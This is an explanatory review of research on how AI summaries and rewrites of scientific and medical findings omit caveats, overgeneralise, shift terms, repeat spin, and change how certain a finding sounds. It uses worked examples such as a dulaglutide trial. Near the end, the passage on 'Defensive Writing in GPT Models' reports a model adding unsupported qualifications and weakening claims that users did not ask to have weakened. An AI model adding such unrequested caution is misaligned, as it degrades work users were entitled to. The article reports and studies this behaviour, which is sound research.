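# How AI systems change the meaning of technical findings when they summarise or explain them

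## What can be lost when a technical finding is retold?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shorten a scientific paper, rewrite it in plain language or explain it to someone who works in another field. Like journalists, press officers and advisers before them, they pass on what experts found to other people. The retelling is usually shorter than the original and uses different words, and its meaning can change too. Researchers study these changes by comparing a retelling with its source to see which parts of the claim are different.

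The source claim is the finding as originally stated, including its population, comparison, size, period and certainty. A qualifier is any part of the claim that limits whom, what, when or how much it covers. A single medical result can have half a dozen qualifiers.

### A diabetes trial in two sentences

Dulaglutide is an injected drug that lowers blood sugar. A review, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, describes a trial in which 154 people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes received weekly injections of either dulaglutide, at 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, or a placebo. After 26 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was below 7% in 51% of those on the drug and 14% of those on placebo.

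*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how ten language models summarise studies. One of the studies was a trial of the drug dulaglutide in youths with type 2 diabetes. The trial's conclusion was that, at either weekly dose, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks, whether or not the youths were already taking metformin or basal insulin, and that it had no effect on body-mass index (BMI). A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, described the drug more broadly as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes.

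| Part of the claim | Trial's conclusion | Model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | youths with type 2 diabetes | the same |
| Outcome | glycaemic control | the same |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | missing |
| Comparison | better than placebo | missing |
| Period | through 26 weeks | missing |
| Other treatment | with or without metformin or basal insulin | missing |
| BMI | no effect | missing |
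| Safety | no verdict | "safe" |

The model dropped five qualifiers. It also changed the past-tense "was superior", which reports what happened to one group of patients, to the present-tense "is effective", which describes the drug in general. The model had some basis for adding "safe", since the trial's abstract reports more stomach and bowel complaints on the drug and a safety profile consistent with the one in adults, but the trial's conclusion does not mention safety.

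Some information was already missing from that conclusion before any model processed it. The trial admitted only patients with a BMI above the 85th percentile, which the abstract states a few lines earlier but the conclusion omits.

### Four kinds of loss

An omitted caveat is a limit or warning that the retelling leaves out, like the line on BMI. An overgeneralisation is a retold conclusion that covers more people, settings or times than the source claim. It is often a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier. Readers can take the generic "statins reduce heart attacks", for example, to mean some statins, most of them or all. A single deletion can cause both errors, as when removing "26 weeks" from the dulaglutide claim omits a caveat and extends the claim indefinitely into the future.

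Certainty distortion occurs when a rewrite meant to preserve a claim's meaning changes how certain the claim sounds. Typically, the rewrite drops a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". People do this as well as machines. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and in one case "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

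The fourth kind, term shift, is a change of meaning when a technical word moves into another field or into everyday language. *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a medical abstract that GPT-4 had simplified. The medical study found that arm-cranking exercise improved the endothelial function of the brachial artery more when the legs received electrical stimulation. Better endothelial function here means that the main artery of the arm became better at widening. The simplified version described the improvement as better "arm function", which a patient would probably take to mean a stronger arm.

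These losses differ from fabrication, the error language models are best known for. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a stretch of the summary that the source document does not support. One system in the study, given a news story about the politician Zac Goldsmith, produced a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". A reader who has the story can point to the invented words in the summary, but can't do this when the error is an omitted caveat.

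A summary can mislead even when everything in it comes from the source. A deliberately absurd randomised trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, found that parachutes did not reduce death or major injury among people who jumped from aircraft. The paper also states that the trial could enrol participants only on small, stationary aircraft on the ground. A summary that omitted this would still report the result accurately, but it would be dangerous to act on. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a paper on misinformation, also distinguishes fabricating a story from omitting what a reader needs to judge it, and places omissions on a range from ordinary summarising to deliberate manipulation.

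### Faithful to the text, or supported by the evidence

A retelling is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summarisation errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says water is odourless would be correct but unfaithful.

Researchers disagree about how much material that goes beyond the source should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, although over 90% of the outside material their systems added was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of this material was true and could provide useful background. Peters and Chin-Yee are stricter, and treat any broadening of the original claim as a fault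 if the user asked only for a summary. They did not assess whether the original authors' conclusions were justified.

A summary can repeat a paper's conclusion accurately and still mislead, because the conclusion may already overstate the data. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the data allow. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an abstract from a breast cancer trial in which the hazard ratio, a comparison of how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data fit a treatment that slows progression by about a quarter as well as one that speeds it up by 14%. The abstract nevertheless concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, with results slightly in its favour.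 A model that repeats this conclusion faithfully also repeats the overclaim. When Yun and colleagues had 22 models write plain-language summaries of abstracts like this one, the spin carried over. A summary saying that the trial had not demonstrated an advantage would have served patients better, even though it would have contradicted the abstract's conclusion.

The dulaglutide sentence goes further than the trial's conclusion, though "effective treatment option" had support elsewhere. In *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action*, Archdeacon (2022), writing as deputy director of the diabetes division at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommended approving the drug from age 10 as an addition to diet and exercise. "Safe" is harder to justify. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* open with a boxed warning that dulaglutide causes thyroid tumours in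 rats, with unknown relevance to humans. They also rule out the drug for anyone with a personal or family history of medullary thyroid carcinoma, a rare cancer, or with an inherited syndrome called MEN 2. Patients in these groups who read only that the drug is "safe" would have no reason to check whether they can take it.

### Why shortening has to lose something

Some text is padding, and an editor can cut it at no cost. After that, cuts start to cost meaning. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, put this in exact terms borrowed from the theory of data compression. A summariser's rate R is, roughly, the length of its summary as a fraction of the text. A distortion function d(s, t) assigns a number to how badly summary s represents text t. For any average distortion D that a reader will tolerate, they define

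R_S(D) = min (1/L̄) · I(S; T | ℓ(T)), over all summarisers with E[d(S, T)] ≤ D.

Here L̄ is the average length of the texts, and I(S; T | ℓ(T)) is the mutual information between summary and text given the text's length. The mutual information measures how much the summary reveals about which text it came from once the length is known. Arda and Yener prove that a summariser that shortens every text to the same fraction of its length cannot keep average distortion within D if that fraction is below R_S(D). R_S(D) falls as D rises, so tightening the length limit eventually forces more distortion.

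Their toy example shows why. Suppose there are only four possible texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, all equally likely, and a short list of permitted summaries. If summaries can be up to three quarters of the original length, each text can have its own, and distortion is zero. At half the length, the lowest possible average distortion is 0.25, and at a quarter it is 0.75. At a quarter, a summary can be only one symbol long, so three of the four texts are summarised as "1", and the reader can't tell which of them was meant. The same can happen with summaries of trials. If a 26-week study and a five-year study are both summarised as "the drug is effective", the reader can't tell them apart.

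Which details are worth keeping depends on d, which somebody has to choose because the mathematics does not determine it. For real texts, Arda and Yener use the distance between numerical representations of the text and the summary. Such a measure will not necessarily give special weight to "stationary", the word that an account of the parachute trial cannot leave out.

Rewriting a finding in plain language can also lose information, even when the text gets only slightly shorter. The 104 abstracts that Trienes and colleagues studied averaged 312 tokens (words or pieces of punctuation), and GPT-4's simplified versions averaged 271. Linguistically trained annotators wrote 1,000 questions that the simplified texts left unanswered. About 74% concerned information that had become vague, and 26% concerned information that had been left out. The largest share of the questions, 42%, came from the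 methods sections, which explain how a study got its result.

### A test for harmful loss

A retelling has to leave some details out, so counting the missing ones is a poor way to judge the damage. A more useful test is whether a reader of the retelling would infer or do something that the source does not support. "Source" here means the study and its data, not just the paper's wording. Otherwise, a retelling could pass the test by accurately repeating a conclusion that presents the results too favourably.

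A parent who reads the dulaglutide summary may wonder whether to raise the drug with a doctor. The missing dose does no harm, because a doctor decides which single-dose pen to prescribe and knowing the figure would not change what the parent does. The missing BMI result, however, could mislead the parent. Related drugs are well known for weight loss in adults, and the trial's participants had high BMIs, so a parent could easily expect the injections to bring a child's weight down. The trial found no such effect, and the review of these drugs in youth warns that the paediatric trials differ from adult findings.

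*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to notes that a model writes from medical consultations. Doctors marked an omission as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Of 1,712 omissions, they marked 286 as major and the rest as minor, so the total was much higher than the number of dangerous omissions. The work comes from Tortus AI, which builds such note-taking tools, and the proportions are specific to its system.

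Which details a summary can leave out depends on the reader. A parent can do without the dose, but a prescriber needs it because they might otherwise assume that the result applies to a larger dose. Someone could misread any sentence, so the test for whether an omission matters only works with a plausible reader and a particular decision in mind.

### How researchers measure the loss

The most direct method is to have people read both texts and code the differences. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, two experts checked each text for generics, present-tense results and recommendations, and a third, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Strict criteria help coders agree, but they also exclude other kinds of loss. A summary that kept the past tense and every quantifier but dropped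 the line on BMI would pass. Trienes and colleagues asked more broadly what missing information a patient would want to know, and agreement on which sentences had lost information was lower, at 0.50 on a comparable scale. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported words in the summary, a method that cannot detect omissions.

In a paired comparison, researchers deliberately change a text and measure how the change affects the reader's judgement. Yun and colleagues took 30 abstracts with spin and 30 edited versions without it, had models summarise both, and had other models rate from 0 to 10 how beneficial the treatment seemed. The spun versions were rated 2.47 points higher by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.32 points higher by OpenBioLLM 70B, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the rater. In the breast cancer example, the edited version also adds death rates that the original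 left out, so the ratings may reflect new information as well as a change of tone. Because the differences were planted, the comparison can't show how often such distortions occur in ordinary use.

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a second model to compare each summary with its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues at the evaluation company Composo tested such judges on 500 pairs of medical notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. These judges ran without extended reasoning, which may have hurt their performance, but *AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine in models that do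 reason at length. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones.

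## Do AI summaries claim more than the studies they summarise?

AI summaries of medical research often claim more than the studies they summarise, or at least they did with the models available up to early 2025. Most of the evidence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the source of the dulaglutide example. They compared the conclusions of 4,900 summaries from ten language models with those of the original texts.

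The originals were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. From each journal, Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, working back from December 2023. The full articles were all clinical studies from the same medical journals. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newest in March 2025.

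The coders looked for three ways a summary can widen a conclusion. It can turn a claim about particular people into a claim about people in general. An experiment on climate disinformation reported harm to "participants' climate change beliefs", and ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". A summary can also move a result from the past tense to the present. In a coffee trial, caffeine "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions, a common kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Finally, a summary can turn a description into a recommendation. One paper said its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that these communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

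Peters and Chin-Yee call a conclusion generalised if the text contains at least one claim of this kind, and restricted if it contains none. A single present-tense sentence therefore makes an otherwise careful summary count as generalised, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

### Gross and net counts

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. ChatGPT-4o, given a plain request to summarise the abstracts, produced 65 summaries with generalised conclusions. It had widened the conclusions of 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed those of 3 generalised ones, a net rise of 45.

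For someone reading a single summary, the gross count of widened conclusions is a better guide than the net count, because a conclusion that the model narrowed in another summary doesn't correct this one. The gross figure of 48% still understates the risk to a carefully worded abstract. Only 80 of the 100 abstracts had restricted conclusions that could be widened, and ChatGPT-4o widened 60% of those.

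The table gives the results for the six newer models, each summarising the same 100 medical abstracts after the same plain request.

| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion | Widened | Narrowed | Net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 | 69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
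| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

Among the older models, LLaMA 2 70B produced 51 generalised summaries, GPT-4 Turbo 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo 34 and Claude 2 19, one fewer than the abstracts themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to be worse. LLaMA fits that pattern well, but OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o and then improved with ChatGPT-4.5.

The paper also reports the differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A statistical model estimated the odds for LLaMA 3.3 at 39 times those for the abstracts, but the count was about four and a half times as high, at 89 summaries against 20 abstracts.

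None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this kind of work. The case is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for its predecessors. Its summaries contained 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the paper reports that difference as significant because the p-value was 0.047. However, the paper's methods section sets a stricter cut-off of 0.025 for this comparison, to allow for running several analyses. By that standard, ChatGPT-4.5's result is not significant either, and five of the ten models overgeneralised significantly, rather than the six the paper reports.

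The gap was wider for full articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times those for the original articles and nearly five times those for expert-written summaries of the same articles. DeepSeek ranked in the middle on abstracts but was the worst of the three on full articles, so a model's score on abstracts is a poor guide to how it will summarise a full article.

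### Almost no room to widen outside medicine

The effect comes almost entirely from medicine, although the study's title refers to scientific research in general. Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, so a model could widen the conclusions of at most 12.

Only the four older models summarised these abstracts. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals gives 88 generalised summaries for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for LLaMA 2 and 86 for Claude 2, against 88 in the originals, so the net change was close to zero. Models may well overgeneralise physics or psychology papers, but the test only counts switches from restricted to generalised, so it cannot detect overgeneralisation when the abstract is already in the present tense. For example, it would miss a summary that extended a finding about students to all adults if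 the abstract contained a single generic claim elsewhere.

### Is the present tense an overgeneralisation?

Peters and Chin-Yee also count each type of change for the four older models. In every combination of model and prompt, the number of abstracts whose claims were widened equals the number changed from the past to the present tense. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, widened the claims in 41 of the 200 abstracts and changed the tense in 41.

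This follows largely from the definitions. A generic must be in the present tense, so a summary that adds one to a past-tense text also adds a present-tense claim. Summaries switched to a generic more often than they switched tense (51 times against 41 for GPT-4 Turbo), but the extra switches occurred where the abstract already had some other generalised claim, so they could not count as newly widened. In practice, the headline figure measures whether a summary puts a result in the present tense when the abstract did not.

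New recommendations accounted for little of the overclaiming. When given a plain request for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo added a recommendation for 5 of the 200 abstracts and removed one for 7. All four older models removed recommendations more often than they added them.

Much therefore depends on whether the present tense misleads readers. The paper's examples suggest that it sometimes does, but in one of them the change of tense seems unlikely to affect any decision. The abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded" that surgery "is associated" with fewer of them. Its sentence keeps the patients, the comparison and the outcome, and attributes the claim to a single study.

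Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable factor that women could change "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes later. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which is a claim about cause. The abstract's wording leaves open the possibility that women with healthier habits differ in other ways that protect them. A reader of the summary would expect adopting healthier habits to lower the risk.

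The paper lists the diabetes sentence as a change from past to present tense, and the surgery sentence as a change to a generic statement. Both count equally towards the total, although only one changes the meaning of the study's finding. The coding has no category for turning a correlation into a cause, which is arguably a worse error than the three it covers.

### What does a summary owe its reader?

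In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay on the study, Grawitch argues that comparing summaries with abstracts predetermines the result. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, so any interpretation counts as an error when judged against them. But people ask for a summary because they want to know what a finding means, and researchers go well beyond the abstract when they discuss their own results. On this view, the study measures how closely models keep to the wording, but not whether they misrepresent the evidence.

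Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this. They write that generics and present-tense claims are essential to science when the evidence supports them, and that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. They did not check whether the evidence supported the wider claims. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, leaves that concession out of its opening and describes the conclusions as "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases. The study showed only that they were broader than the originals. The 73% figure also comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, when prompted to avoid inaccuracies.

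Grawitch's premise that abstracts are the cautious part of a paper is less certain. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different sections of papers stated the main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. The papers came from eight journals, with between 193 and 2,955 usable articles each. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally strong. One model produced all the ratings, and MDPI published all eight journals. The ratings also don't measure how broadly a claim is applied, and a discussion can hedge a claim carefully while extending it to everyone. Still, if abstracts state results more firmly than discussions do, a summary that goes further than the abstract starts from a claim that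 is already relatively strong.

A claim that goes beyond the study can still be correct, because the model may draw on many other studies it has read about. In *Generics in science communication*, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its high ratings of generic claims by citing established knowledge. But the dulaglutide summary doesn't distinguish "effective", which had support outside the trial, from "safe", which lacked that support for some patients. Someone who asks what a trial found needs to know which claims come from the trial and which come from the model's background knowledge. A summary can include both if it reports the trial's result first and then describes separately what other evidence adds.

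Grawitch's objection therefore casts more doubt on the percentages than on the underlying worry. Finding out how many of the widened conclusions were unjustified would require checking them against the broader evidence. Neither side has done this, but it is feasible because Peters and Chin-Yee have published their coded texts.

### Limitations that never reach the reader

A summary can also claim too much by leaving out facts that readers need to judge the result. Doctors in Toronto found this problem while building a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries of 96 trial abstracts with the originals. When told only to summarise the abstract, the models correctly stated the patient population in 91.7% of cases and the primary outcome in 84.4%. They correctly stated the comparison group in only 75.8%,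 blinding (whether patients or doctors knew who was getting which treatment) in 59.7%, and the sample size in 44.8%.

These figures combine omissions with errors and rest on one reviewer's reading. The models were also old, mostly from the GPT-3.5 generation, and a more detailed prompt raised all the figures. But the pattern makes sense, because a plain summary usually covers who was treated and what happened, and is much less likely to include how many people took part. A doctor who reads that a drug reduced strokes will treat the finding differently if the trial had 60 patients rather than 6,000.

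Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had four models answer questions about papers on microbes and cancer, then compared their long answers with those of experts. GPT-5 made no factual errors, but it left out 67 pieces of information that the experts had included. Most of these were minor. The exceptions were in answers about methods, where the models often failed to consider sample size, the country a study came from and possible errors in the paper. GPT-5 also included 62 correct points from the papers that the experts had not mentioned, but the experts were better at covering the points that a study's reliability depends on.

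Papers often state no limitations for a summary to preserve. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, cite a count by Ioannidis in which 17% of articles in top journals mentioned limitations in the main text, and 1% in the abstract or a dedicated section. They also gathered 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where many of the peer reviews are public, and used a model to extract limitations from the papers and reviews. The papers listed six or seven on average, and the reviews added another 10 to 12. A summary that repeated every limitation stated in such a paper would still miss most of the weaknesses its reviewers had found.

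Simply asking the model to supply the missing limitations doesn't achieve much. According to Al Azher and colleagues, models tend to give generic warnings about biased data or limited generalisability, or repeat limitations the paper already admits. The generic warnings would fit almost any paper, so they tell the reader little about this one.

### Do models fall for spin?

Authors sometimes go further than omitting a weakness and spin a disappointing result as a good one. Yun and colleagues, who gave the earlier breast cancer example, cite a finding that about 60% of trial abstracts contained spin when the main result was not statistically significant. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* used a model to screen 663 psychiatric abstracts and found possible or probable spin in 296 (44.6%). The model had been right 95.8% of the time on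 a reference set of 60 abstracts.

Before they looked at lay summaries, Yun and colleagues asked all 22 models to rate the treatment's benefit directly from the paired abstracts, which came from cancer trials. On the same scale of 0 to 10, the models rated the benefit 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract was spun. When clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question in an earlier study, the difference was 0.71. In the breast cancer pair, both versions report the same hazard ratio and confidence interval, so a reader who went by the main result would have little reason to change the score. The models' ratings seem to have depended more on how the abstract interpreted the result.

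The models could often recognise spin when asked about it directly. Average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even the models that were right more than 80% of the time gave higher benefit scores to the spun abstracts, by a wider margin than the experts did. Evidently, models that could detect spin didn't necessarily allow for it when asked about something else, and a request for a plain summary doesn't ask about spin either.

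To see whether this held outside cancer, Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral versions of 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average difference fell to 1.99 points. For lay summaries of these abstracts, it was between 0.80 and 1.70 points, depending on which model did the rating. That was less than half the difference the same models gave for the cancer abstracts. GPT-4o may have left some spin in the neutral versions, which would shrink the difference, and no experts rated this set. The effect was in the same direction, but the cancer results alone probably overstate its size.

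Yun and colleagues could not establish whether the lay summaries made the spin stronger. Because only models rated the summaries, their effect on patients is also unknown.

Spin also complicates the figures from Peters and Chin-Yee, who count a summary as faithful if it repeats an abstract's exaggeration in the same tense. Their totals therefore include some harmless changes of wording and miss some serious exaggeration, and it isn't clear which is larger.

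### Are newer models any better?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on current models. The most recent system they tested is almost two years old. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal check on a single paper, Peters and Chin-Yee's own.

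*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the closest systematic test of this question. It compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five sets of texts, including research papers rewritten as science news. Raters who did not know which summaries were human-written scored those summaries higher on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than humans on coherence. The models also used fewer modifiers per noun. Modifiers often limit a claim, as in "youths with type 2 diabetes", so using fewer could make claims broader, but the study did not test this.

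Their results for science news were less one-sided. When the check counted anything absent from the paper as an error, the human versions scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered when true background information was no longer counted as an error. Human science writers add context, which a strict comparison with the source marks as wrong. Grawitch makes a similar complaint about how such comparisons treat models.

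Two other comparisons are more favourable to the models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation about as well as specialists did, but it tested only one document, which is too little to rule out a difference. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, write very short summaries of 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were absent from the abstract, compared with 46% in summaries by researchers. The models kept closer to the original wording, but a summary can broaden a claim without adding any new words, for example by deleting "through 26 weeks" from the dulaglutide conclusion.

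## Do AI rewrites make findings sound more certain?

A rewrite can change how certain a finding sounds even when it keeps the same patients, comparison and tense. Peters and Chin-Yee would code "this drug may relieve asthma in adults" and "this drug relieves asthma in adults" the same way, because both are in the present tense.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then compared how certain the originals and the rewrites sounded. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, though some leaned towards caution. How common the problem looks depends a great deal on how small a change one counts.

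### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose a function c gives any text a certainty score between 0 and 1. For a source x_o and a model's rewrite x_M, the certainty difference is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o).

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the source and negative when it sounds less certain. Belem and colleagues define the certainty distortion of a set of rewrites as the share in which δ is not zero. They also divide the number of increases by the number of decreases. If a model rewrites ten sentences, and four come out more certain, two less certain and four unchanged, distortion is 60% and the ratio is 2. A model with three increases and three decreases in ten sentences would also have 60% distortion, but its ratio would be 1. It would be just as likely to distort any single sentence, but would not favour increases or decreases.

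Nobody has a dependable way to measure how certain a text sounds. Older classifiers that score one text at a time give most scientific sentences a high certainty score, which leaves little room for the score to rise when a rewrite sounds more certain. One of them gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

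Belem and colleagues therefore compared the two texts directly by giving both to GPT-5.4 mini, without saying which was the original, and asking which presented its main finding more confidently. The model answered on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders. If the two answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

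### How often certainty shifts

Each model paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science, and also rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and, as a separate task, put them into simpler language. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed, and the ratio of increases to decreases across the two tasks for each type of material.

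| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Ratio, science | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 1.7 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 2.0 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
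| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 0.6 |

Even a plain paraphrase of a scientific finding changed how certain it sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. According to one source sentence, the culture of a medical specialty and peer influence "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude wrote that such a decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

Rewriting findings as news raised the figure to about 75% for Claude and Gemini. Both tended to use stock phrases from science journalism. One paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, but Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", and its figure rose much less. The figure for human-written news stories about the same findings was 23.9%, although their writers did not work from the same instructions.

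The rates for radiology were lower, between 12.5% and 38.3%. The prompts may explain some of that gap. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so models had to replace words like "may" or "suggests", and the replacements rarely have exactly the same strength. The radiology paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and the one for simplifying required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation.

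The balance of increases and decreases also depends on how certain the original findings sound, because a finding that already sounds completely certain can only become less so. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the 100 least certain scientific findings with the 100 most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between 50% and 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, and between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones sound less certain. If the models had only pulled findings towards a middling level of certainty, the two rates should have been closer.

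### Models that lean towards caution

Belem and colleagues describe their results as a general bias towards inflating certainty, but the results from larger models complicate this. They ran bigger versions of three of the models on the news task and reported the total distortion and the increases in certainty. Subtracting the increases from the total gives the decreases.

| Model, rewriting science as news | More certain (%) | Less certain (%) |
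|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The full GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Claude's bias shrank as the models got larger, but Gemini's did not. However, when GPT-5.4 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% of them and lowered it in 2.8%.

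Later GPT models can add much more caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened 38% of the original claims or limited them to the tested settings, and denied another 7.9% as originally stated. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and denied 0.4%. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals.

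When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added such qualifications. Most of the qualifications returned when the request was for a scientifically accurate paragraph, even though it didn't mention reviewers. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. They found that its retractions mostly corrected claims that the authors had overstated, but that most of the qualifications it added were of no use to a careful reader.

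These percentages come from revisions made for authors, so they don't carry over to summaries for outsiders. But they do show that readers can't correct for a model's wording by assuming it always exaggerates. The same finding could lose its hedges in one version and gain new ones in another, depending on the model and what it was asked to do.

### How far to trust the judge

Almost all the figures from Belem and colleagues come from asking one model which text in a pair sounds more certain. To check its answers, they recruited people to compare 240 of the pairs, and kept the answers of 129 annotators who judged 20 pairs each. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), even though a screening test had admitted only people who chose the majority answer on at least four of five practice examples.

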